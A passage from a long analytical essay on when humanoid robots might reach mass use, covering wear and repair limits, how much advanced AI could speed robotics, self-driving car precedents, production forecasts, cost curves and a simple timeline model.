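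Optimists reply that these are ordinary engineering problems, which companies solve as they build and sell more robots. Unitree can get a sample of a redesigned actuator within weeks, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, while a Western company may take over three months. A cheap robot also doesn't have to last long. Unitree's $27,300 G1 must work only 2,730 hours, or about six months at 112 hours a week, to bring its purchase cost down to $10 an hour, while a $200,000 robot must work 20,000 hours.

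Lee partly accepts this reply. He says that an AI civilisation that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could keep repairing or replacing robots that broke down every week, but he thinks it would need vastly more. If a billion robots each needed two hours of repairs a week, the work would occupy 50 million full-time technicians. If robots did the repairs and took three times as long as technicians, the work would occupy about 5% of the fleet. This assumes that robots could do the repairs, and they are still bad at some of the tasks involved, such as plugging in cables inside a cramped machine.

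Lee also points out that a cut finger heals, and that nobody knows how to manufacture anything that heals like that. He thinks the human hand might therefore always keep an advantage at some tasks, though he isn't sure. Replacing worn fingers would work almost as well if spares were cheap enough, but today's robots can wear out their fingers quickly.

### Which milestones could these limits delay?

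The price of electricity shouldn't delay any of the milestones. A billion robots drawing 500 watts for 16 hours a day would use about 2,900 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a tenth of what the world generates now. That would require new power stations, but anyone who forecasts a billion robots is already assuming a lot of construction.

Batteries will mainly delay robots that work far from a charger. In a warehouse or a home, robots lose some working time to charging, but the owner can recover most of it with a spare battery.

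Heat has little effect on first demonstrations, which usually last only minutes. It could delay paid deployment and cost parity in heavy work such as construction or lifting patients, where a robot has to produce large forces repeatedly. The G1's progress since 2024 suggests a delay of years rather than decades, even without new kinds of actuator.

Wear is the most serious of the four because it affects cost parity and everything after it, and engineers can't easily speed up the tests. A robot running 16 hours a day takes 625 days to reach 10,000 hours. A company could reach the same total in a week by running 100 robots for 100 hours each, but it would find only the faults that appear in the first 100 hours. Running parts hotter or under heavier loads speeds up some kinds of wear, though doing so might not have loosened Agility's cable. Testing three designs in turn for 10,000 hours each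 would alone take just over five years, about half of Cotra's ten years but only a tenth of Lee's fifty.

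## How much could more capable AI speed up robotics?

Cotra's ten years leave time for only a few rounds of such tests, but she also expects AI systems to become far more intelligent in the meantime. Many people who expect very capable AI within a few years expect capable robots soon afterwards, even though robotics is progressing more slowly today.

Their reasoning usually starts with AI research. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can build better systems, which then do the research even better, in a process called an intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says that a shortage of computing power could slow this process, but that smarter researchers would use the available computers more efficiently. Better algorithms account for about half of AI's scaling since 2020. The same essay lists factory construction and regulation as obstacles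 to automating the rest of the economy, and better algorithms don't help as much with those.

### What the forecasts assume about robots

The most detailed account is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote with several colleagues. In it, an imaginary US company automates most of its own research during 2027, and by mid-2028 its AI is far better than the best humans in every field. The US and China then set up special economic zones in which AI plans all the work. Other forecasts that rely on AI make different assumptions:

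| Forecast | What the AI can do | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Outperform the best humans in every field by mid-2028 | A million new ones a month by the end of 2028; the robot economy doubles in about a year |
| Forethought | Control robots as well as people control their bodies | The stock doubles in about a year at first, and eventually in days or weeks |
| Cotra | Learn unfamiliar physical tasks from textbooks and by trial and error | Enough to run mines, chip factories and power stations, possibly within five years and probably within ten |

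The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than 800 times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025. China made 12,800 that year, about 90% of the world total, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The comparison is a bit unfair because, in notes to the scenario's alternative ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland count every new kind of robot, including immobile ones that are closer to machine tools. But 12 million is still 21 times the number of robot arms made each year, which Denain and Rivière put at about 570,000.

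To show that a robot economy could double in a year, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year, weighing about two tons each, and the factory probably weighs well under a million tons, so it would take less than a year. This is decent evidence that industry can process material quickly enough, but weaker evidence that factories could copy themselves that fast, because the factory makes cars rather than presses and welding robots, and the calculation leaves out the weight of the suppliers' factories.

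The scenario's authors say that it is roughly their single most likely outcome and that their median dates are later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for the arrival of the AI programmer that starts the process.

Forethought expects physical work to speed up later than AI research, and more slowly at first. Its researchers guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, whereas AI algorithms do so every year or less. They estimate the first doubling time of the robot stock partly by imagining a humanoid that costs $100,000 and can do any physical task as well as a person. It works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, so it replaces six workers on $40,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Building new factories would raise the estimate to a year or two, and replacing paid engineers with AI would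 lower it to about a year. The same paper later gives "a few years", so the estimate is rough.

Today's robots would do much worse. If a $100,000 robot were three times slower than a person and worked 20 hours a day, it would replace about 1.2 workers and take just over two years to pay for itself. SemiAnalysis assumed that a Unitree G1 lasts two years. If the $100,000 robot also lasted only two years, it would wear out before earning the price of a replacement, so the number of robots could not grow from their own earnings. Better AI would probably make the robot faster, but Forethought's doubling times apply only after robots can do everything people can, so they don't help much in estimating when that will be.

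### Better training and better simulators

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes forecasts of this kind for imagining that a superintelligent AI solves robotics without saying what it would have to solve. The essay accepts that automated researchers could invent training methods that learn more from each example. If a new method needed only a tenth of the data, Goldberg's 100,000 years of data (876 million hours) would shrink to about 88 million hours. That is still about 175 times what Generalist had in April 2026.

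But researchers have to test new methods, and while they can test a language model entirely on a computer, a robot has to try the task in the real world. Inference Magazine is right that this is slower and more expensive, though the delay needn't be long for learning algorithms. Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real-world trials in its study of pretraining. If each took five minutes, one robot would need 150 hours, but a rich AI company could afford a hundred robots, which would finish in an hour and a half.

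A lot of robot training is ordinary programming, which AI is already good at. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to write a formula that scores the robot's success, run the training, notice when the robot has found an unintended way to score well, and rewrite the formula. Anthropic tests whether its AI model Claude can train a program to control a four-legged robot in simulation. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that Claude could not yet do this entirely by itself in November 2025.

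AI could also improve the simulators. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, which learned from video games, can turn a single image into a consistent 3D world that lasts up to a minute. According to Inference Magazine, it is much easier to imagine such models helping with plans and coarse movements than with fine finger control. Even with more capable AI, somebody has to measure how slippery a particular wet can is or train the robot to handle the whole range of slipperiness.

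Training in simulation works better than the essay suggests. The controller that let the SharpaWave hand change a light bulb learned in simulation, yet it worked on the real hand. It needed separate training for each object, but AI systems could do large amounts of this training.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say their superintelligent AIs would still need real-world experiments as well as simulation, but far fewer experiments than human experts would. They also expect Tesla and other companies to have large fleets of robots supplying data by 2027. That now looks early for Tesla, which started its first Optimus production line only in October 2026.

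### New skins and muscles

Even with perfect software, robots would be limited by the hands available today. The Shadow hand, which its makers bill as the world's most advanced five-fingered hand, can carry 4 kg, according to figures that Inference Magazine takes from another newsletter. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kg, while an average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. The magazine's essay argues that better software would make today's robots useful for some jobs, but that doing all human work would require a major advance in hardware.

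Its example is a robotics programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds these projects among others:

| Part | What the teams are developing |
|---|---|
| Skin | A material that conducts more electricity the harder something presses on it; a conducting sheet that detects force from changes in voltage; a sensor that uses magnetic fields |
| Muscles | Stacked layers of droplets and electrodes that squeeze together; braided sleeves for muscles driven by air or liquid; a rubbery material that contracts when current flows; a soft pouch that moves fluid around; synthetic muscle fibres |
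| Gears | Magnets that replace a gearbox; a smaller version of an existing magnetic actuator; clutches that let several joints share one gearbox |

Most of these projects try to avoid the limits of the electric motor, which is heavy for the force it produces, works poorly at small sizes and generates a lot of heat. Several depend on new materials. The rubbery muscle, for instance, needs a very high voltage, which its developers are trying to lower.

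AI could help by predicting which materials are worth making, or by working out where to put the sensors in a robot's skin so that the wiring stays simple and the skin stays flexible. But the predictions depend on measurements of real materials, and a simulation is a poor substitute for a month of hard use. Inference Magazine concludes that AI would reduce the number of prototypes without eliminating them, and that the time needed to make and test the remaining ones would then limit progress.

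How much time AI saves depends on which parts of development it changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new robot finger takes ten rounds of development, each with two months of design, two of manufacturing and two of testing, for a total of five years. If AI makes the design work instant, development still takes 40 months. If the AI also chooses its prototypes so well that four rounds are enough, development takes 16 months. This is why the essay's argument can't rule out a large speed-up. An AI company could also test fifty designs at once instead of one, which costs more but takes no longer.

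Ordinary organisation also affects the speed of development, since Unitree already gets redesigned actuators within weeks without superintelligent AI. Wear tests are harder to shorten because a faster test may miss some faults.

### An AI at the controls

One reader of the essay replied that an AI wouldn't need to do any robotics research at first, because it could steer the robots that already exist. People learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours. The reader argues that if AI systems were no better at this than people, there would have been no real intelligence explosion. The reader, who claims no expertise in robot hardware, also had the impression that remote-controlled robots are more capable, cheaper and easier to mass-produce than the rest of the industry suggests.

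The teleoperation experiments support much of this, since people can often do things with a robot that its own software can't. An AI might do even better, because it wouldn't have to translate the movements of a human hand into those of a robot hand.

But the reply is partly true by definition, because an AI that can do everything a human operator can do will be able to operate a robot. The disagreement is about when such an AI will exist. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that it will arrive at the same time as AI that excels at mathematics and programming. Even an ideal operator couldn't make the Shadow hand lift 10 kg, and it couldn't run more robots than factories had built.

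Another reader expects slower progress. At first the robots are too few and too crude, so people have to do the experiments and build the factories. Better robots then help build more factories, and the process gradually speeds up until it no longer needs people. Factories and power stations take years to build, so this reader expects a substantial delay between superintelligent AI and an economy that runs without people. The two replies are compatible if the first is about useful robots and the second is about self-sufficient AI.

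### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic has measured how much a general AI model helps people program a robot. In August 2025 it randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team got a four-legged robot and a day to make it fetch a beach ball. They first had to steer it with the manufacturer's controller, then connect their own computers and write a program to drive it, and finally make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

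The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong advice on the internet, gave up on the easiest method, and needed a hint from the organisers.

Claude wasn't an advantage on every task. The team without it was quicker to write a control program and to track the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. That team also told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

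The experiment lasted one day and had two teams. The participants normally used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have been slower than people used to working without AI, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in favourable results, though it had little reason to publicise the near miss.

The more useful result came from the second phase of *Project Fetch*, when Anthropic repeated the tasks with a newer model working alone. Before the first experiment, the company had found that Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks by itself (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of the work. Benzinga reports that it matched or beat both human teams on the tasks tested, with far less code than the team that had used Claude.

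The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It could bring the robot to roughly the right place, but moving the ball requires watching it constantly and correcting each push. AI Beat (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the attempts as "poorly controlled and not successful". Anthropic added that language models were far from having solved robotics.

I would say the result shows that programming skill transferred to physical problems. AI Beat makes the broader claim that it is a clean demonstration that general reasoning transfers.

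Connecting to sensors, finding a ball in an image and planning a route are software problems, and the robot's built-in software moved its legs. Pushing a ball is a control problem, which AI had still not solved after ten months of rapid progress.

Part of the difficulty is that large models may react too slowly. If a model needs two seconds to study an image and choose a command, a ball rolling at half a metre a second will have moved a metre by then. Toyota's robot models, by comparison, make a new plan every 0.8 seconds. In the notes to *AI 2027*'s alternative ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland have large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet, with smaller AIs in the robots' bodies taking over when there is no connection. For fast tasks, this would work only if the large AIs could react quickly enough despite the connection delay.

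Physical Intelligence's results on Holson's tasks fit the same pattern, since a general vision-language model did far worse than one that had also trained on robot data. So far, progress in general AI has carried over well to writing robot software and has helped robots recognise objects and plan, but it has carried over much less to their movements.

### People with earpieces

An AI that can't control a robot hand could still direct human workers. In *AI 2027*, the AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct workers in every detail of building the new factories. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that this guidance lets workers convert factories about five times faster than the US did in the Second World War, but say they are very uncertain.

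Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. Workers would become about twice as productive, better-run companies would triple output, and the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs and moved into manual work. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

The factor of three looks the most doubtful. It comes from comparing top companies with average ones, and top companies often have better machines as well as better managers. Forethought partly allows for this, but better instructions don't shorten physical processes such as concrete setting.

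For robotics, the recordings might matter more than the extra output. If a million workers each wore a camera for 2,000 hours a year, they would record two billion hours a year and pass Goldberg's 876 million hours in just over five months. Much of the footage would be repetitive, and video doesn't capture what the hands feel. But the work would be far more varied than sorting packages, and employers would already be paying for it.

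Lee doubts the AI would know enough to give the instructions. In his debate with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan have unwritten knowledge about particular machines.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experimenting. Her first answer seems stronger, at least while the Taiwanese experts are still there to learn from. Inference Magazine's objection also applies to her second answer, because experimenting on a chip factory takes time and ruins chips.

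### Doing without ordinary robots

Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without good humanoids. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories, and eventually developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January 2026 post, she suggests that AIs might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

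Small machines could copy themselves faster than large ones because they have more surface relative to their volume, which lets them take in material faster relative to their weight. Forethought notes that some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Living things also show that self-copying machines don't need rare materials.

But bacteria only make more bacteria. To replace robots, the tiny machines would have to build chips and power stations, or something that does the same job. Forethought accepts that bacteria may be too simple for this, and uses flies and rats instead because they have brains. But flies and rats also only make more of themselves, so these comparisons show how fast a complicated thing can copy itself, and very little about how long it would take to invent a useful self-copying machine.

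Inference Magazine's objection also applies here, since laboratory work happens in real time. But it is weaker, because an experiment on cells that divide every hour can give a result by the next day, while a 10,000-hour test of a robot's joint takes more than a year.

Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aircraft are better than birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near making one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He expects that enough smart AI would probably find a solution, but says it might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra doesn't think anyone can justify giving a faster route a very low probability. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has seen how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people can invent things.

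This makes Cotra's forecast a poor guide to when robots will match people. Suppose someone gives ordinary robots a 40% chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years, and tiny machines an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 52% (1 − 0.6 × 0.8). That person would agree with Cotra that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, but would still think ordinary robots will probably not achieve it by then.

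## How long does it take to get from a working robot to millions in use?

A company that builds a working robot, with or without help from AI, must then manufacture it in large numbers and persuade customers to rely on it. The closest recent precedent is the self-driving car, which companies also promised to deliver within a few years.

### What companies promised for cars

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the Google project that became Waymo, said in a talk that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, never got a licence. A year later Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, Lyft's president, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of his company's rides within five years, and that owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

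When Understanding AI recalled these predictions in September 2026, Urmson's son was about 22, Waymo was running driverless taxis in 11 cities, and nobody could buy a fully self-driving car. Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which Brooks calls tiny compared with the number of cars there. Waymo planned to expand from five major US cities to ten in 2026, but in May it cut back its freeway driving after several safety incidents.

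The cars also need more human help than a passenger might notice. Brooks says customer agents answer calls from passengers, remote staff give the cars commands (such as to ignore a dead traffic light during a power cut), and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. Julian, who says he has no inside information, told ChinaTalk that he doesn't think the remote staff steer the cars, because the connection is too slow. As he understands it, a car in trouble pulls over somewhere safe and requests instructions.

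### Why the last cases took so long

According to Understanding AI, the biggest obstacle may be the huge number of rare situations. If there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles, it will meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Fixing one kind removes only a ten-thousandth of the problem, and engineers may wait a long time for a second example to test the fix on. They fix the common failures first, so progress looks fast until only the rare ones are left. This is one reason it was so hard to extrapolate from Waymo's early 99%.

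Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. American drivers travel very roughly 100 million miles for each death. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% sure that its cars have a lower death rate than that, a company needs them to drive three times as far, or 300 million miles, without a death. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 100 cars would need 60 years and 4,000 cars would need 18 months. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are more common, but they still need a fairly large fleet to show that a larger one would be safe.

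Proving reliability is much quicker for many manual jobs. To show that a robot drops fewer than one box in 10,000, a company's robots must handle 30,000 boxes without a drop. A hundred robots moving 90 boxes an hour each would do that in under three and a half hours.

The same arithmetic is much less favourable for a heavy robot that might fall on someone. If customers would accept one serious injury in ten million working hours, a thousand robots working 5,000 hours a year would need six years without a serious injury to show they were safe enough.

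### Is it 2015 again?

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote in a recent blog post that there has been "a real breakthrough", but that robot learning for manipulation now feels the way self-driving cars felt in 2015. If robots took as long as cars, people in about a dozen cities could hire one in 2037, with remote staff standing by.

Robots will certainly meet rare situations, probably more of them than cars do, since homes vary more than roads. They will need support staff too. In the Weave laundry trial, one helper could look after about a dozen robots. At that ratio, a million robots would need about 83,000 helpers, and 100 million would need over eight million.

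The regulation of self-driving cars is a better guide to robots in public places than to robots in private ones. On 4 July 2026 Waymo's cars caused hours of traffic jams across the north of San Francisco, and the company needs the support of city governments. A robot that packs boxes in a private warehouse can't block a street, although its owner still has to deal with safety standards and insurance.

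The comparison with cars is too pessimistic in some ways. As Understanding AI points out, a humanoid's mistakes may be less likely to kill someone, so companies can sell robots that are much less reliable than a car has to be. Goldberg's package-sorting robots need help several times an hour and are still worth what they cost.

Developers today can also start from pretrained models. In March 2026 Generalist showed a robot putting a phone into its box and taking it out. The company said it had only a few days to prepare and did no training in the exhibition hall. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that this was the best demonstration they saw at the event, because a change in lighting alone used to make such a robot fail. But engineers find it hard to work out why a neural network failed, and Waymo still expands one city at a time despite using a foundation model.

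In other ways, self-driving cars were easier to develop and deploy than humanoid robots. They don't have to handle objects, and other drivers try to avoid hitting them. Waymo could also install its equipment in cars that factories were already making, whereas humanoid companies have to build factories for their robots.

### A box on wheels

Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour, had few of these difficulties and still spread slowly. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says he doesn't think the company needed any major breakthrough, at least in hardware. He suspects the robots spread slowly because of a combination of the engineering work needed to make them more reliable and easier to repair, the cost of the people who maintain them, and thin profits.

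Thin profits alone could largely explain why a working robot spreads slowly. Suppose a delivery robot makes 3,000 deliveries a year, and each robot costs $6,000 to add. If the company makes a dollar on each delivery, a robot earns enough to pay for a second one in two years. At 20 cents a delivery, that takes ten years. Investors could pay for faster growth, but they would have little reason to at that profit. A humanoid that costs only slightly less than a worker would have the same problem, even if it worked perfectly.

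### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks published an essay arguing that people make bad forecasts because they jump between four time scales:

| What happens | How long it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Model neurons date from 1943, but neural networks took over image labelling only in 2012 |
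| Hype spreads | No fixed time, but it can be very fast | Adverts for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
| A well-engineered product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | Over 50 years of use at scale | Shipping containers |

Brooks adds that once a technology works in the laboratory, big improvements often arrive every six months or so. Robot learning seems to be in this phase now. Forecasters who extrapolate from this pace will expect factories to expand production and customers to adopt robots just as quickly.

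Brooks's argument is persuasive about the order of events but weaker about the number of years, which depends on when he starts counting. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway, and in 2012 he first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars. Counting from those dates, self-driving cars have taken either 39 or 14 years to reach their present small scale. His earlier essay *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes his own contribution to a field that took thirty years to start becoming practical and is now central to drones and mobile robots. Brooks chose these examples, and someone else could choose faster ones.

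When a reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that there was no reason to believe it. But some hardware has spread much faster than his third time scale allows. Apple sold about 12 million iPhones in its 2008 financial year and 125 million in 2012, so sales doubled every 14 months. Brooks notes that electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US car sales in 2025, but in China they went from about 5% of sales to about half in five years, counting plug-in hybrids.

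These products were easy to adopt because phone buyers didn't have to reorganise anything, and electric cars use the same roads and drivers as petrol cars. A robot that a hotel could put to work on its first morning might spread like that, but one that takes engineers months to set up probably wouldn't. The Chinese example is also relevant because China makes nearly all the world's humanoids.

### How many humanoids, and who buys them?

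Published counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ by a factor of three. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the lowest, about 7,000, an International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figure that covers only industrial and professional use. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, gives the highest, over 20,000, but that is the number made. The research firm Omdia gave 13,000 (People's Daily Online, *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, 2026), and its rival IDC gave 18,000 (CGTN, 2026).

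Output has grown quickly since then. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, compared with about 16,000 in the whole of 2025. Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 to over 40,000 from China alone. The lower figure comes from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The higher one comes from the head of a Chinese industry body, who had an obvious reason to prefer a high number, and is reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

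Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots to ship worldwide in 2026. That looks realistic, because its count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three quarters of the robots in Counterpoint's count for the first half of the year. AgiBot shipped 9,700 and Unitree over 7,000. Tesla, Figure and Agility shipped between 150 and 500 each in 2025. Unitree complains that AgiBot's total includes robots on wheels, as El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports. The same article gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use, from which the numbers of robots below follow:

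| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Robots, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Research and producing training data | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding and serving the public | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Smart Analytics Global, the source of the 19,100 figure, says that over 70% of the robots it counted went to industrial and commercial uses, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms may be using different categories, since hiring a robot to dance at a shopping centre opening is a commercial use.

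Even the humanoid robots in factories are mostly still being tested. The IFR's secretary general says carmakers have "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in each plant. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks and shops, and Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept. Fortune (2026) cites Morgan Stanley as saying that many of the 2025 orders in China came from state-owned companies. These companies can keep buying robots that don't pay for themselves, so their orders are weaker evidence of usefulness than a private warehouse's.

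Toyota may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026).

### Eleven doublings

Suppose the world makes 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and will eventually make 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles it makes now. Output has to grow 2,000-fold, which is 11 doublings (log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11.0). If only the 18% or so in factories and warehouses count, the starting figure is about 9,000 and the number of doublings is 13.4. The table shows the first year in which output would exceed 100 million:

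| Output doubles every | Starting from 50,000 | Starting from 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2032 | 2033 |
| Year | 2037 | 2040 |
| Two years | 2048 | 2053 |

The growth rate matters far more here than the disputed number of existing humanoids, because starting with half as many delays the result by only one doubling. Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and 2026 imply a doubling about every seven months, but industries usually grow fastest when they are tiny. The next table compares that rate with the rates implied by several forecasts and with figures for ordinary industrial robots from the IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application*. IDC (2026) and Gizmochina (2026) give the end points for the IDC and Omdia forecasts.

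| Robots per year | From | To | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | 16,000 in 2025 | 50,000 in 2026 | 7 months |
| IDC | 18,000 in 2025 | 510,000 in 2030 | 12 months |
| Bank of America | 90,000 in 2026 | 1.2 million in 2030 | 13 months |
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 in 2026 | 500,000 in 2030 | 16 months |
| Omdia | 13,000 in 2025 | 2.6 million in 2035 | 16 months |
| Industrial robots (IFR) | Under half of the 2024 figure in 2014 | 542,000 in 2024 | Just under 10 years |

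Factories have bought useful industrial robots for decades, but annual installations took most of a decade to double because the machines suit only some jobs. If humanoid installations reached 500,000 a year and then grew at the same rate as industrial robot installations, they would take about another 75 years to reach 100 million a year. Fast growth to 2030 would therefore be fairly weak evidence about 2040, unless the robots could do many more kinds of work by then.

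The forecasters also have a financial interest in the industry. Banks can earn fees when robot companies sell shares, and research firms sell their reports to people who hope to profit from the industry. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 robots for 2026 already looks too high by Counterpoint's count. To match it, Counterpoint would have to count 52,000 in the last quarter alone, over three times its third-quarter figure. By the Chinese industry body's count, the forecast would look reasonable.

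Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion humanoids by 2050 requires slower growth than it seems to. If annual output starts at the 1.2 million that Bank of America forecasts for 2030, and no robots wear out, it would have to grow by 30% a year. Shipments of professional service robots grew by 24% in 2025, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). But humanoid output would have to keep growing by 30% a year for twenty years, reaching about 230 million a year by 2050.

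According to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley's narrower forecast for China is sales of 446,000 robots a year by 2030, in a market worth $15 billion. The forecast excludes prototypes, trials and robots that companies make for their own use.

### Will robots get cheaper?

Dividing $15 billion by 446,000 gives about $34,000 per robot. Smart Analytics Global expects worldwide sales of 60,000 robots worth $1.6 billion in 2026, or about $27,000 each. The two figures cover different markets, but they suggest that sales could grow greatly by 2030 without a lower average price. One possible reason is that customers would buy larger, more capable robots instead of small ones that dance.

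For a given design, the cost usually falls by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. After *d* doublings, a robot that cost *C* costs *C*(1 − *r*)*ᵈ*, where *r* is the saving per doubling. Companies will have made about 70,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, so a total of 100 million is about 10.5 doublings away. At that total, a $27,000 robot would cost about $2,600 if the saving is 20% per doubling, roughly the rate for solar panels, or about $8,900 if it is 10%.

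The lower rate may be more realistic because many robot parts are already mass-produced for other products, and robot makers can't get the savings from that a second time. Julian says that robot makers adapted motors from electric skateboards and power drills, and that camera sensors now cost two to five dollars because phones use them.

A cheaper robot also reduces only part of the customer's cost. According to Understanding AI, a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work. If the price is 40% of the total, a customer who got the robot for free would still pay the other 60%. Each new use of a humanoid still typically takes a lot of setup and training. A factory with fifty identical workstations can share that work among them, while fifty small firms with one workstation each would have to do it separately.

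Raw materials are unlikely to limit production. A hundred million 35 kg robots a year would weigh 3.5 million tonnes, less than 3% of the weight of the cars the world makes in a year. But if each robot had 29 joints, like Unitree's G1, they would need 2.9 billion actuators a year. Chinese companies also supply more than 97% of humanoids, so a trade dispute could slow growth elsewhere. For now, the limit is a lack of customers. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and its government has warned them about a bubble.

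### When does the clock start?

Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, but he seems to disagree with Cotra less than this suggests. She asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and output went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 a year. Lee largely agreed, apart from his doubts about repairs.

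Cotra's own example gives much the same answer as Lee's estimate. If output starts at 1,000 robots a year and doubles every year, factories take almost 17 years to make their first 100 million robots and 20 years to make a billion. Cotra and Lee mainly disagree about whether the growth has already begun.

If today's humanoids need only better software, the period between a working robot and millions in use has already begun. If production started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, factories would have made 100 million robots by the end of 2036, which fits Cotra's ten years. If today's humanoids also need better hands, that period hasn't begun. Sales in 2026 can't settle this, because robots can be sold for uses that don't require good hands, such as entertaining visitors at a theme park.

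## How do the assumptions add up to a date, and what would test them?

A forecast date depends on several assumptions, including whether mass production has already begun. A small model can show how they combine. Its numbers are invented, and each is the length of a stage in years.

| Input | What it covers | Fast view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Software that can learn most manual jobs | 3 | 12 |
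| Hardware | Hands, motors and bodies good enough for those jobs | 2 | 15 |
| Reliability | Working day after day with little human help | 2 | 10 |
| Scaling | Growing from the first useful robots to mass use | 5 | 15 |

Companies develop software and bodies at the same time, so a robot can do the work once the slower of the two is ready. The other stages come afterwards:

years to mass use = max(skill, hardware) + reliability + scaling

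The fast view gives 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 years, and the slow view gives 15 + 10 + 15 = 40.

Reliability is a separate stage because a robot can have a skill long before anyone can leave it to work unsupervised. The dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues, mainly from experience with self-driving cars, that more data or one kind of model won't simply make a robot able to handle rare situations. Developers also need ways to detect that a robot is about to fail and to trace its behaviour back to the training data.

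### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows the total when one input in each view takes the other view's value.

| Input changed | Fast view (normally 10 years) | Slow view (normally 40 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 19 | 40 |
| Hardware | 22 | 37 |
| Reliability | 18 | 32 |
| Scaling | 20 | 30 |

Cutting the slow view's skill time from 12 years to 3 doesn't change its date, because a good enough body still takes 15 years. Two people could therefore both expect software to master manual work by late 2029, yet one would expect mass use of robots in 2036 and the other in 2066. Lee's position is a bit like the second person's, since he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years.

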